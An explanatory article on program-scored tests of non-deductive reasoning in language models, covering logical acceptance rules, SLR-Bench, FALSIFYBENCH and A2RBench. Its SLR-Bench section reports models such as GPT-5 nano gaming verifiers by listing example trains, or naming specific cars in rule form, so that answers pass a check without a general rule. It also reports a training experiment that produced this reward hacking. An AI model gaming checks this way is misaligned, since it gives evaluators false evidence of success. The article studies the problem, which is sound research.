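# Program-scored tests of abductive, inductive and defeasible reasoning in language models, and how far their symbolic ground truth can be trusted

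## What it means to score non-deductive reasoning by program

In non-deductive reasoning, the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. A doctor who infers an illness from symptoms reasons this way, as does a child who has seen ten birds fly and expects the eleventh to. Such reasoning includes induction (finding a general rule behind instances), abduction (finding an explanation for something observed) and defeasible inference (drawing a conclusion that later information can cancel). Since about 2020, researchers have built tests of all three for language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots. In many of the newer tests, a computer program marks the answers instead of a human judge. This needs explaining, because these inferences are not proofs that a program can check.

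### Four inferences about one bird

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician who coined the word "abduction", divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction by rearranging the parts of a syllogism. In a deduction about a bird called Tweety, the rule is that all birds fly, the case is that Tweety is a bird, and the result is that Tweety flies. If the rule and the case are true, the result must be true.

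Swapping the rule and the result of a deduction gives an induction, such as concluding from "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies" that all birds fly. This induction is weak with a single bird and better with a thousand birds picked at random. Swapping the case and the result instead gives an abduction, such as concluding from "all birds fly" and "Tweety flies" that Tweety is a bird. This seems like a guess, since Tweety might be a bat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* works through the same swaps with coloured balls in an urn, and notes that before about 1865 logicians commonly put all non-deductive arguments into one class of "probable" arguments.

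This scheme has no separate category for defeasible inference, which starts from a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions, called a default. For example, birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to withdraw the conclusion, although neither premise was false. Defeasible inference, unlike deduction, lacks a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls monotony: if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them.

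| Inference | Given | Concluded | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All birds fly; Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies | Nothing, if the premises are true |
| Induction | Tweety is a bird; Tweety flies | All birds fly | A penguin |
| Abduction | All birds fly; Tweety flies | Tweety is a bird | Tweety is a bat |
| Defeasible inference | Birds normally fly; Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies | Tweety is a penguin |

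The table separates the three kinds of reasoning more cleanly than the literature does. Induction and abduction are also non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn their conclusions. For example, we would drop the guess that Tweety is a bird on learning that it has fur. All three kinds are therefore defeasible, but researchers who build tests mostly use the word more narrowly, for applying default rules and withdrawing their conclusions when an exception turns up.

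Peirce later moved from syllogisms to treating the three inferences as phases of inquiry: abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction draws predictions from it, and induction tests them. "Induction" therefore came to cover testing as a whole. Later philosophers also changed the meaning of "abduction". Peirce used it for how people come up with hypotheses, but most modern writers use it for how people justify accepting one, which they also call "inference to the best explanation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* points out that Peirce's writings on the subject never mention a *best* explanation.

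The border between induction and abduction is also unsettled. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction as a special case of abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) instead calls an inference inductive if it appeals only to observed frequencies, and abductive if it appeals to explanatory considerations. By that criterion, someone who has seen many elephants, all grey, makes an abduction if they infer that all elephants are grey because this would best explain the sightings.

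The confusion carries over into work on language models. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in these models, found no agreed definition. Some researchers have a model choose among ready-made explanations, while others have it write one. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) treats induction and abduction together, as proposing whatever would explain the observations. For example, if Sally, Polly and Amy are cats and all three are cute, "all cats are cute" explains why they are cute. A test's name therefore doesn't reliably show what it tests, and it is more informative to look at whether the model has to supply a rule, a fact or an exception.

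### Why there is no one right answer to mark against

Marking a deduction is easy in principle, because the conclusion either follows from the premises or does not. In non-deductive reasoning, the premises leave more than one answer open. If we know only that birds fly and that Tweety is in the air, Tweety may be a bird, a bat or a thrown toy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against Peirce in 1958 that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, which Peirce had himself acknowledged.

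Induction has the same problem. If three sparrows fly and a penguin does not, "all birds except penguins fly" fits these cases, but so do "all small birds fly" and "all brown birds fly". With defaults, the problem is how far an exception should reach. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates this with a theory that birds fly and a penguin that does not. One could exempt that penguin, all penguins or all birds. Each repair removes the conflict, and the observation alone cannot show which is right. Even the answer to "does Tweety fly?" depends on everything else one knows, and logicians disagree about what to conclude when two defaults conflict.

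A test that compares every response with a single reference answer will therefore mark some good responses wrong. Sun and Saparov also say that the ambiguity of non-deductive reasoning makes it hard to define a "verifiable reward", an automatic signal that an answer was right or wrong. Much current training of language models depends on such a signal.

### Turning the question into a deductive one

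Program-scored tests usually check whether a hypothesis meets specified conditions, rather than whether it is true or the best one. The test-maker fixes a finite background theory, which consists of the facts and rules given to the model, and an acceptance rule, which lists the exact conditions a hypothesis must meet. Checking a hypothesis against those conditions then requires only deduction.

In Peirce's account of abduction, the second of three steps is deductive. We observe a surprising fact; if hypothesis A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. If "a matter of course" means "a consequence of the background theory plus A", a program can determine whether the second step holds, but not whether there is reason to suspect A.

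The machinery for this is older than language models. A theory *entails* a sentence when the sentence is true in every situation in which the whole theory is true: "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin" together entail "Tweety is a bird". The *closed-world assumption* is the convention that whatever a theory neither states nor implies counts as false. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database tells the client that there is none, and so treats the database as complete. A *logic program* is a list of facts and if-then rules in which "not" means "there is no proof of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-monotonic logic gives one for Tweety, with the arrow read as "if":

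```
flies      ←  bird, not penguin
not-flies  ←  penguin
bird       ←  penguin
```

If the only known fact is *bird*, nothing proves *penguin*, so *not penguin* holds by default and *flies* follows. If the known fact is *penguin*, the third rule yields *bird*, but the first rule no longer applies, and the second yields *not-flies*. A *solver* is a program that computes what follows from the facts and rules. The process is entirely mechanical, but the inference is defeasible because a new fact, *penguin*, removes the earlier conclusion, *flies*.

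A verifier uses a solver to check a proposed answer. Suppose the three rules apply to any animal, the theory contains no facts about Tweety, and the observation is that Tweety flies. A model proposes "Tweety is a bird". The verifier adds this to the theory, recomputes the consequences, finds "Tweety flies" among them and accepts the answer. It would reject "Tweety is a penguin", because the theory would then imply that Tweety is a bird that does not fly. It would also reject "Tweety is a bat", a reasonable explanation for why an animal flies, because the theory has no rule about bats. "Tweety flies" makes the observation follow trivially, so the acceptance rule needs a condition that excludes it.

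Written out for abduction, with T for the background theory, o for the observation and h for the hypothesis, a typical acceptance rule has these parts:

- h has a permitted form and does not merely restate o;
- T alone does not entail o, so that there is something to explain;
- T together with h entails o;
- T together with h contains no contradiction.

For induction, h is a rule and the program checks what it implies about each listed example. For a default that has gone wrong, h is an exception, and the conditions concern what disappears. Write E(T) for everything that follows from T, defaults included, and q for the prediction that the observation contradicts. Cooper and colleagues' verifier then accepts an exception of permitted form if

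q ∉ E(T + h)  and  E(T) \ {q} ⊆ E(T + h).

The exception must remove the bad prediction and leave every other prediction in place. "Tweety flies" must no longer follow, but "Tweety does not fly" need not be proved. Cooper and colleagues also leave the observation out of the theory, because stating it as a fact could remove the bad prediction before the model had done anything.

The background theories can come from a curated source (Cooper and colleagues draw theirs from the Gene Ontology, a database of what is known about gene products) or from a generator. Sun and Saparov's generator builds a family tree of invented concepts with names like "wumpus", gives them properties and members, and hides some of the statements. It then produces observations that the hidden statements would explain, and turns the remainder into English. The hidden statements serve as the reference answer, but Sun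 and Saparov report two scores. *Strong accuracy* requires a match with the reference answer, while *weak accuracy* requires only that the model's hypotheses explain all the observations, so it also accepts explanations that differ from the hidden statements.

### Human labels, and what programs replaced

In the first large tests of these inferences for language models, people supplied the correct answers. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced αNLI (abductive natural language inference), in which a model reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations. For example, Jenny leaves a window open when she goes to work and comes home to a mess; a plausible explanation is that a thief got in. Online workers wrote the plausible explanations and changed up to five words in them to make implausible ones. The best model of the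 time chose correctly in 68.9% of cases, compared with 91.4% for the majority vote of three people and about 50% for guessing.

Part of that gap was deliberate, because Bhagavatula and colleagues had filtered the items to keep pairs of explanations that BERT, a leading language model at the time, often failed to distinguish. The filter lowered BERT's score from over 88%, but a version of BERT given only the two explanations, without either observation, still scored 59.5%. In 2026, Salimi and colleagues measured 87.2% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o. They ran some of their tests on subsets, so their results are only loosely comparable with those from 2019. Still, identical scores from two models released so far apart raise the question of how much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

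The starting point for defeasible inference was δ-NLI, which Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues introduced in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). In one example, a glass has fallen, so presumably it broke, and the update is that it landed on a pile of laundry. The model must classify the update as weakening or strengthening the conclusion. Correctness is a matter of human opinion, since an update counts as a weakener if a human would most likely find the conclusion less likely after learning it. The annotators agreed only moderately well, with scores of 0.62 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The labels could also be partly predicted from the update sentence alone. A model that saw nothing else beat the baseline of always giving the more common label by 15 to 20 percentage points.

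Program scoring gives the same answer the same verdict every time, which removes disagreement between annotators. The program can also give credit to different answers to the same item. A generator can produce unlimited new items, which helps when a model may have seen the old ones in training. Because the prompt contains every fact the model needs, a wrong answer cannot be due to missing commonsense knowledge. Sun and Saparov object to commonsense tests because these tests do not separate having knowledge from reasoning with it.

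Scoring by program loses most of what made Jenny's case interesting. To score her case this way, somebody would have to write down a theory of windows, burglars, wind and untidy flatmates, and the verifier would reject any good explanation that the theory's author had not foreseen. Bhagavatula and colleagues had turned to plain language to avoid this problem. Earlier research on abduction had mostly used formal logic, which they judged too rigid for the full complexity of natural language. The newer tests return to formal logic and leave that objection largely unanswered. Their English is often just formulas put into words. In Sun and Saparov's test, templates turn the logic into sentences and GPT-4o then paraphrases them, with a manual check that the meaning is unchanged.

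### Three claims behind one verdict

When a verifier marks an answer correct, readers can easily infer more than the program has computed. They may take the mark to involve at least three separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One claim is that the program computed the verdict correctly, meaning that it interpreted the model's answer accurately, applied the stated logic and found the right consequences. This is a question about software and formal semantics, and it can be settled about as firmly as anything in the field, but only relative to the theory supplied. If the theory contains the rule that all birds fly and the fact that penguins are birds, a correct verifier will accept the conclusion that penguins fly.

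The acceptance rule must also capture the task the test-maker had in mind, which even a perfect solver cannot ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on Peirce says that virtually no philosopher of science now holds entailment to be sufficient for explanation, yet entailment is the core of what these programs check. In the penguin case, "Tweety is an exception" withdraws the bad prediction and keeps all the others. It satisfies Cooper and colleagues' conditions, but a biologist would learn nothing from it. The choice of task and scoring may also change results a great deal. Salimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two tests in which a model must supply a missing premise for a small stated theory, and it scored 99.6% on one (AbductionRules) and 21.5% on the other (ProofWriter). Some of that gap may be because one test is harder, but neither score can be taken as the model's ability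 at abduction.

The remaining claim is that a model that passes has reasoned in the way the test is meant to measure. This claim can be false even when the verdicts are correct and the acceptance rule is sensible, because the model may have memorised similar items or found a shortcut that satisfies the verifier without the inference. Cooper and colleagues solved all 336 tasks in their own evaluation with simple symbolic procedures and no language model. A perfect score on those tasks could therefore come from a routine that exempts whichever individual caused the trouble without considering what kind of thing it is.

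## Induction: finding a rule that separates labelled examples

Induction looks the easiest of the three kinds of inference to score by program, because the examples come with labels. A verifier can apply a proposed rule to each example and compare the result with the label. But this check also accepts answers that contain no general rule, and in 2026 researchers found that some language models often give such answers.

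### Two conditions on a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of AI that learns logical rules from examples. An ILP task consists of a background theory B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. The learner has to find a hypothesis H, made up of one or more rules, that meets two conditions. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) takes them from a 1994 paper by Stephen Muggleton and Luc De Raedt:

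- completeness: B together with H entails every example in E⁺;
- consistency: B together with H entails no example in E⁻.

"Consistency" here means that H never labels a negative example as positive. The word usually means that a theory contains no contradiction.

A standard illustration, which goes back to the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski in 1980, uses toy trains. Some travel east and others west, and the learner has to work out what the eastbound trains have in common. Suppose there are two trains, and B contains these facts:

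```
has_car(train0, car0).   has_car(train1, car1).
car_color(car0, red).    car_color(car1, blue).
```

The positive example is *eastbound(train0)*. The negative example is *eastbound(train1)*, since train1 travels west. One hypothesis that works is:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This rule is written in Prolog, a logic programming language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". It makes a train T eastbound if T has a car C and C is red. A solver can set T to train0 and C to car0, find both conditions in B and derive *eastbound(train0)*. Train1 has only a blue car, so the solver cannot derive *eastbound(train1)*, which counts as false under the closed-world assumption. The rule therefore separates the two trains correctly. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" would also do so, and two trains are not enough to determine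 which rule is right.

### How SLR-Bench makes and grades its tasks

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLR-Bench, a set of about 19,000 such train tasks. For each task, a generator first picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car". It then makes up random trains and uses the rule to label them, keeping a train only if the task still needs one with that label. It stops when the task has all the trains it needs, half eastbound and half westbound. Because the hidden rule produced every label, each task has at least one solution.

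The tasks fall into 20 levels of difficulty, in four tiers of five. Higher levels have more trains, longer trains, more properties to consider and longer hidden rules.

| Tier | Levels | Trains per task | Cars per train | Predicates (properties and relations) | Conditions in the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–5 | 2–6 | 1–2 | 5 | 1–2 |
| Easy | 6–10 | 6–12 | 2–3 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| Medium | 11–15 | 14–22 | 2–6 | 7–9 | 2–5 |
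| Hard | 16–20 | 24–32 | 5–6 | 10–12 | 4–5 |

The generator also changes its method after level 5. In the basic tier, it builds each westbound train by copying an eastbound one and altering only the properties that the hidden rule mentions. A model can then find the answer by comparing two nearly identical trains. From level 6, the generator draws every train independently, so the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the rule. A language model writes 30% of the rules at these levels, which adds more complicated ones, such as "there are more green cars than yellow cars".

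To grade an answer, a program runs it in Prolog and computes three scores. One records whether the answer is valid Prolog. The overall score is 1 if the answer meets both ILP conditions and 0 otherwise, and this is what the reported accuracies count. The partial score is the share of trains that the answer labels correctly:

partial score = (eastbound trains entailed + westbound trains not entailed) / all trains

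Half the trains are westbound, so a rule that matches no trains gets a partial score of 0.5. Models are prompted for the shortest correct rule, but any rule that fits, however long, gets full marks under the published formulas.

On the 2025 leaderboard, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, solved 99% of basic tasks, 93% of easy ones, 74% of medium ones and 45% of hard ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 93%, 29%, 2% and 0%. Some of o3's failures were format errors, since only 80% of its answers were valid Prolog, compared with all of GPT-4o's.

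### Listing the trains instead of finding a rule

Suppose a model answers the two-train task with a single line:

```
eastbound(train0).
```

Adding this line to B makes *eastbound(train0)* follow, because it is now a stated fact, and *eastbound(train1)* still does not follow. The answer is complete and consistent, so it meets the ILP conditions and passes an extensional check, which looks only at the labels of the listed examples. It is the inductive counterpart of explaining why Tweety flies by answering "Tweety flies". Symbolic ILP systems usually avoid such answers by limiting the forms a rule may take.

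Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured how often language models do this. They gave each model 1,000 SLR-Bench tasks, 250 from each tier, and ran every answer through two checks. One was the extensional check. The other was a renaming check, which they call isomorphic verification: the program gives every train and car a new name, leaves properties such as *red* and *short* alone, and runs the same answer again. The example becomes:

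```
has_car(t1, c1).      has_car(t2, c2).
car_color(c1, red).   car_color(c2, blue).
```

The rule about red cars still classifies t1 as eastbound. The line *eastbound(train0)* now fails, because there is no train0 and the line doesn't make t1 eastbound. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check but fails the renaming check.

A general rule cannot fail in this way. Let Φ be the renaming. Renaming every object in a valid derivation leaves it valid, so B ∪ H entails an example e exactly when Φ(B) ∪ Φ(H) entails Φ(e). If the rule H mentions no individual train or car, then Φ(H) = H, so it does equally well on both versions of the task.

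The shortcuts took two forms. In one, the model listed the eastbound trains, as GPT-5 mini did in a task with *eastbound(train0)*, *eastbound(train1)* and so on up to train9. In the other, the answer looked like a rule but named particular cars. GPT-5, for example, made a train eastbound if it had any car from a list running from car0_1 to car10_1. Helff and colleagues suggest that this second form shows pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for an answer of the form *eastbound(Train) :- Body*, and a list written as a rule fits that form.

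### Which models took the shortcut

Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts occur only in reasoning models trained this way. The table gives their counts for most of the models they tested. "Presumed" means they inferred the training method, because OpenAI does not publish it.

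| Model | RLVR | Hard tasks solved, by the renaming check | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
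| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | Presumed not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 |

The count for GPT-5 mini at high effort is the sum over the four tiers, but the paper's text gives 84. The table omits GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and two smaller Ministral models, none of which took a shortcut.

GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the hard tasks and took the shortcut in another 184 of 250, so an extensional check would have scored it at about 77%, far ahead of GPT-5. But the leaderboard in *SLR* gives it 2% on hard tasks, for the same total cost of $2.81, so the two tables probably rest on the same answers. The grader behind the earlier *SLR* table must have rejected the lists, even though the published formula would accept them.

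The counts only partly support the conclusion about RLVR. Every model that took a shortcut was trained with RLVR, or presumably was. But OLMo-3 32B, OLMo-3 7B and GPT-5 mini at low effort also had this training and took none, so RLVR alone is not enough to cause shortcuts. The comparison group is also weak, because only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid Prolog and most of the GPT models without RLVR are older than those with it. GPT-5 nano took nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so any pooled trend mostly reflects that one small model.

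Comparisons between closely related models are more useful. OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented OLMo family, had the same training as OLMo 3 32B but with a longer RLVR phase. It took 13 shortcuts where version 3 had taken none, which fits the idea that more RLVR brings out the behaviour, though 13 in 1,000 is a small number. GPT-5 mini went from 0 to 59 shortcuts between low and high reasoning effort, but the number of hard-tier tasks it really solved rose more, from about 20 to 110. The extra effort therefore went mostly into finding rules.

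The best evidence about cause is a training experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The model had not yet had RLVR. One copy received its reward from the extensional check and the other from the renaming check, with everything else the same. In the extensional run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the renaming run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

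This shows that an extensional reward can teach a model to list examples, and that in this case a better check removed the incentive. It does not show that OpenAI's models learned the habit the same way, since nobody outside the company knows which verifiers it used. The experiment also had only one run per verifier, with one small model and one kind of task.

### What the renaming check misses

An answer can avoid names and still describe the trains one by one. Suppose one eastbound train has a short red car with a railing and another has a long white car with full walls. A model could write:

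```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red), car_len(C,short), has_wall(C,railing).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,white), car_len(C,long), has_wall(C,full).
```

An answer with a line like this for every eastbound train passes the extensional check, provided the lines are detailed enough that no westbound train matches. It also passes the renaming check, because it refers only to colours, lengths and walls. At level 20, which has 16 eastbound trains of five or six cars each, fully describing every train would take several hundred conditions, while the hidden rule has five. Such an answer would classify new trains as badly as a list of names would, so some tests add held-out cases or limit the answer's length.

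The renaming check does little more than stop answers from depending on object names. A count of zero shortcuts means that no accepted answer depended on names, but the accuracy figures could still include some descriptive answers. In other domains, the check could also be too strict. A rule such as "everyone who reports to Alice has a key" may be true of an office, but it would fail the check once Alice was renamed.

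Each task in *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) presents several small worlds of objects. The answer must be a single formula with one variable, which the program runs on every object in every world. If the vocabulary has no names for individual objects, a model cannot list them, but it can still write a long formula that describes each positive object.

### What happens when training rewards wrong answers

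A wrong answer that a verifier accepts is a false positive. The harm false positives do in training seems to depend on their pattern. Random mistakes largely average out, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on this question, reports one experiment in which training still worked well with random errors in up to 15% of verdicts. A fixed weakness means the same wrong answer is rewarded every time, and the model can learn to exploit this if it produces that answer during training. In another of the studies, the verifier was a judge that sometimes accepted empty answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, and 88% of the false positives were empty.

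Two papers from late 2026 also find that flawed verifiers harm training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on an exact verifier with training on deliberately degraded ones. One verifier that accepted too much lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, and a second lowered it more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose during training while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

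Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm in a preregistered experiment on writing code, where the verifier is a set of tests that a program must pass. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other used a larger set of about 105 per task. Each group had five runs, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps. The original tests accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and an audit found that nearly half of these had real bugs. On new tasks, however, the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher. The rate of rewarded false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the model produced the same wrong outputs before any training.

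One possible reason for the difference is how widely a single trick applies. In Zhang's tasks, each wrong program exploited a gap in the tests for one particular problem, so learning it was of no use elsewhere, whereas listing the eastbound trains works on every SLR-Bench task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this factor by varying how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the rate of false positives fixed. According to its subtitle, sharing "both suppresses and amplifies" the exploitation. Model size could also explain part of the difference, since Zhang's models were smaller than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

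### Games in which the model chooses its own tests

SLR-Bench gives the model a fixed set of examples, but a scientist usually has to decide what to look at next. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests this part of induction by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which also fit the rule. The rule was any increasing sequence, which they could have learned only by trying a triple that broke their guess.

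Let H be the set of items that fit the player's hypothesis and R the set that fit the hidden rule. If H lies wholly inside R, every test from inside H gets the answer "yes", so only an item outside H but inside R can show that the hypothesis is wrong. If H is too broad, containing all of R and other items too, the player can only discover the error by testing items from inside H. The best strategy therefore depends on how the two sets overlap, which the player does not know.

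FALSIFYBENCH replaces the numbers with words. In one game the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all of them vertebrates, and has to discover that the rule is "animals". The player can propose new triples or guess the rule, for up to 20 turns. Bertolazzi and colleagues selected 100 games built from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and always drew the starting words from a narrower category within the one that defines the rule.

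Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of games, followed by the openly available GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Models that mostly tested examples they expected to fit did worse. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the odds of success were about 60 times lower when every test was of this kind than when none were. The difference is this large in large part because the games deliberately start players with hypotheses that are too narrow. Failed games also tended to include hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". Of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, 92% included at least one.

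In these games, a second copy of the same model answers the player's questions and decides whether the final guess is right, whereas SLR-Bench is scored by a program. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check one test and one guess from each game. Agreement on the guesses ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat, where 1 is perfect agreement. The top score is therefore probably reliable, and some of the lower ones are less so. Errors in the answers had no clear effect on success, although that result is based on only two checked turns per game.

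### Puzzles with a rule that runs backwards

In a third design, the model has to give the result of applying a rule to a new input. In one puzzle from *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), CAT becomes LiHCa and HELLO becomes OBMgMgP, and the model has to convert the word BACK. Each letter stands for the chemical element whose atomic number is the letter's place in the alphabet, so the answer is HeHLiNa.

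Language models write the puzzles, and it is hard to catch the faulty ones without human checking. Ma and colleagues require the model to supply two Python functions, f to transform an input and g to undo the transformation. A program then checks that g(f(x)) = x for every input in the puzzle. Ma and colleagues prove that a puzzle that passes has a unique solution. The main step is that if f(x₁) = f(x₂), applying g to both sides gives x₁ = x₂, so f never turns two different inputs in the puzzle into the same output.

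This uniqueness is weaker than what a solver needs, because it concerns inputs and outputs once the rule is known, while the solver sees only examples and has to find the rule. Suppose [1, 2] becomes [2, 1] and [3, 4] becomes [4, 3], and the solver must work out what [5, 6, 7] becomes. Reversing the list gives [7, 6, 5], and swapping the first two items gives [6, 5, 7]. Both rules fit the examples, and both pass the check because applying either one twice restores the original list. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can fit the same examples, and they leave it to a language model to judge whether the examples are sufficient. The check is useful for catching faulty code, but it excludes every rule that loses information, such as sorting a list.

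The benchmark has 1,054 items. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best with 40.9%, followed by GPT-5 with 39.0%. On a subset of 108 items, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8%. Ma and colleagues compare this with 68.5% for humans, a figure that comes from five computer science PhD participants. Five computer science undergraduates averaged 48.3%, and five undergraduates from other subjects averaged 25.2%, below Gemini 3 Pro.

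The models' low scores may come partly from format failures and answers that broke down before reaching a conclusion. The "collapse rate", which covers both, was 39.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 100% for Qwen3-8B, which scored zero. GPT-5 mini marked the answers, although a program had already computed the correct outputs. It was also one of the models that wrote the puzzles and one of those tested.

A2RBench also uses renaming, but applies it to the puzzle before the model sees it. On items that do not depend on outside knowledge, Ma and colleagues replaced each symbol with another, such as 0 with *a*, without changing the structure. GPT-5's score fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 34.2% to 32.5%. This measures whether a model can find the rule in unfamiliar symbols, whereas the SLR-Bench check measures whether an answer the model has already given depends on names.

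Another finding, that more complex inputs are sometimes easier, is doubtful. Ma and colleagues measured an input's complexity as the ratio of its size after gzip compression to its original size. In the set of variations that scored highest, the compressed inputs were on average more than four times the size of the originals. Gzip adds roughly 20 bytes to anything it compresses, so a ratio this high mostly indicates very short inputs. The instructions for this set asked for edge cases such as empty lists, which are easy to transform.

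### Whether written-out reasoning hurts induction

Jin, Luo and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) that reasoning models were worse at induction than non-reasoning models. The tests used chess, poker, dice and blackjack, with invented rules mixed in among familiar ones. For example, a model might have to work out from a record of 10 to 12 moves that a chess piece moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On the familiar rules, most of the eight models scored above 90%. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65% and the reasoning models scored below 25%.

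Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how errors build up. Let e be the distance between the model's current belief and the right answer. Step k changes it to

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ,

where γ is how far the model moves its belief at that step, α is how relevant the step is to the problem, and ε is random error. A relevant step shrinks the old error, a misleading one (with α below zero) enlarges it, and every step adds some noise. They conclude that there is a best length of reasoning, after which further steps do harm. That needs more than the equation, however. If γ is constant and the steps are independent, the average squared error moves in one direction only and never falls and then rises.

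They also sorted the errors by hand. The most common was misusing arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers, which made up 40–61% of errors depending on the game and model. When they gave the models a fixed template, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy on some of the invented chess and dice rules rose by 20–40%.

The comparison supports the title's claim less clearly than it might seem, because the reasoning models were different systems from the ordinary ones and often smaller. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the far larger DeepSeek-V3, and Grok-3-Mini with Grok-2. GPT-4o was also both one of the models tested and the judge of whether each answer matched the hidden rule. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving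 the same model different instructions. On tasks from biology and chemistry, scores generally fell when models had to state a rule before applying it. This result is narrower because Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the paper's three main models, kept its usual hidden reasoning in both conditions.

In later results, by contrast, more reasoning mostly went with higher scores. On SLR-Bench, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 26% to 74% on medium tasks and from 8% to 44% on hard ones, under the stricter renaming check. On A2RBench's 108 items, GPT-5 used about 3,200 tokens per item and scored 38%, while the newer GPT-5.4 used about 1,000 and scored 23%. Reasoning models also led in FALSIFYBENCH, except the smallest ones, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 12% and 21% of games, fewer than any model without extended reasoning.

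Newer models do better still when a verifier corrects them. *ALBI* (2026) lets a model propose a rule, test it on the examples and try again, up to 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 standard ILP tasks this way, in fewer than two rounds on average. Popper, a symbolic program with no language model, also solved all 30, in about a quarter of the time the fastest model took. None of these tests repeats the invented chess and card rules, so they don't show whether newer models still miss an odd rule hidden among familiar ones.

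## Abduction: supplying the missing fact or cause that explains an observation

In the train puzzles, a model had to find a general rule that covered many cases. In tests of abduction, the model usually gets the rules and has to find a fact about one case that would explain an observation. A program can check such an answer easily, but the standard logical definition of an explanation is so loose that test designers have to add restrictions to exclude trivial answers.

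### The logical definition

The logical definition of abduction is the core of the acceptance rule from the Tweety example. In symbols, if the background theory T does not entail the observation o, the hypothesis h must satisfy

T ∪ {h} ⊨ o  and  T ∪ {h} ⊭ ⊥,

where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊥ is a contradiction. The second condition matters because in classical logic a contradictory theory entails every sentence. Without it, any h that contradicted T would explain everything.

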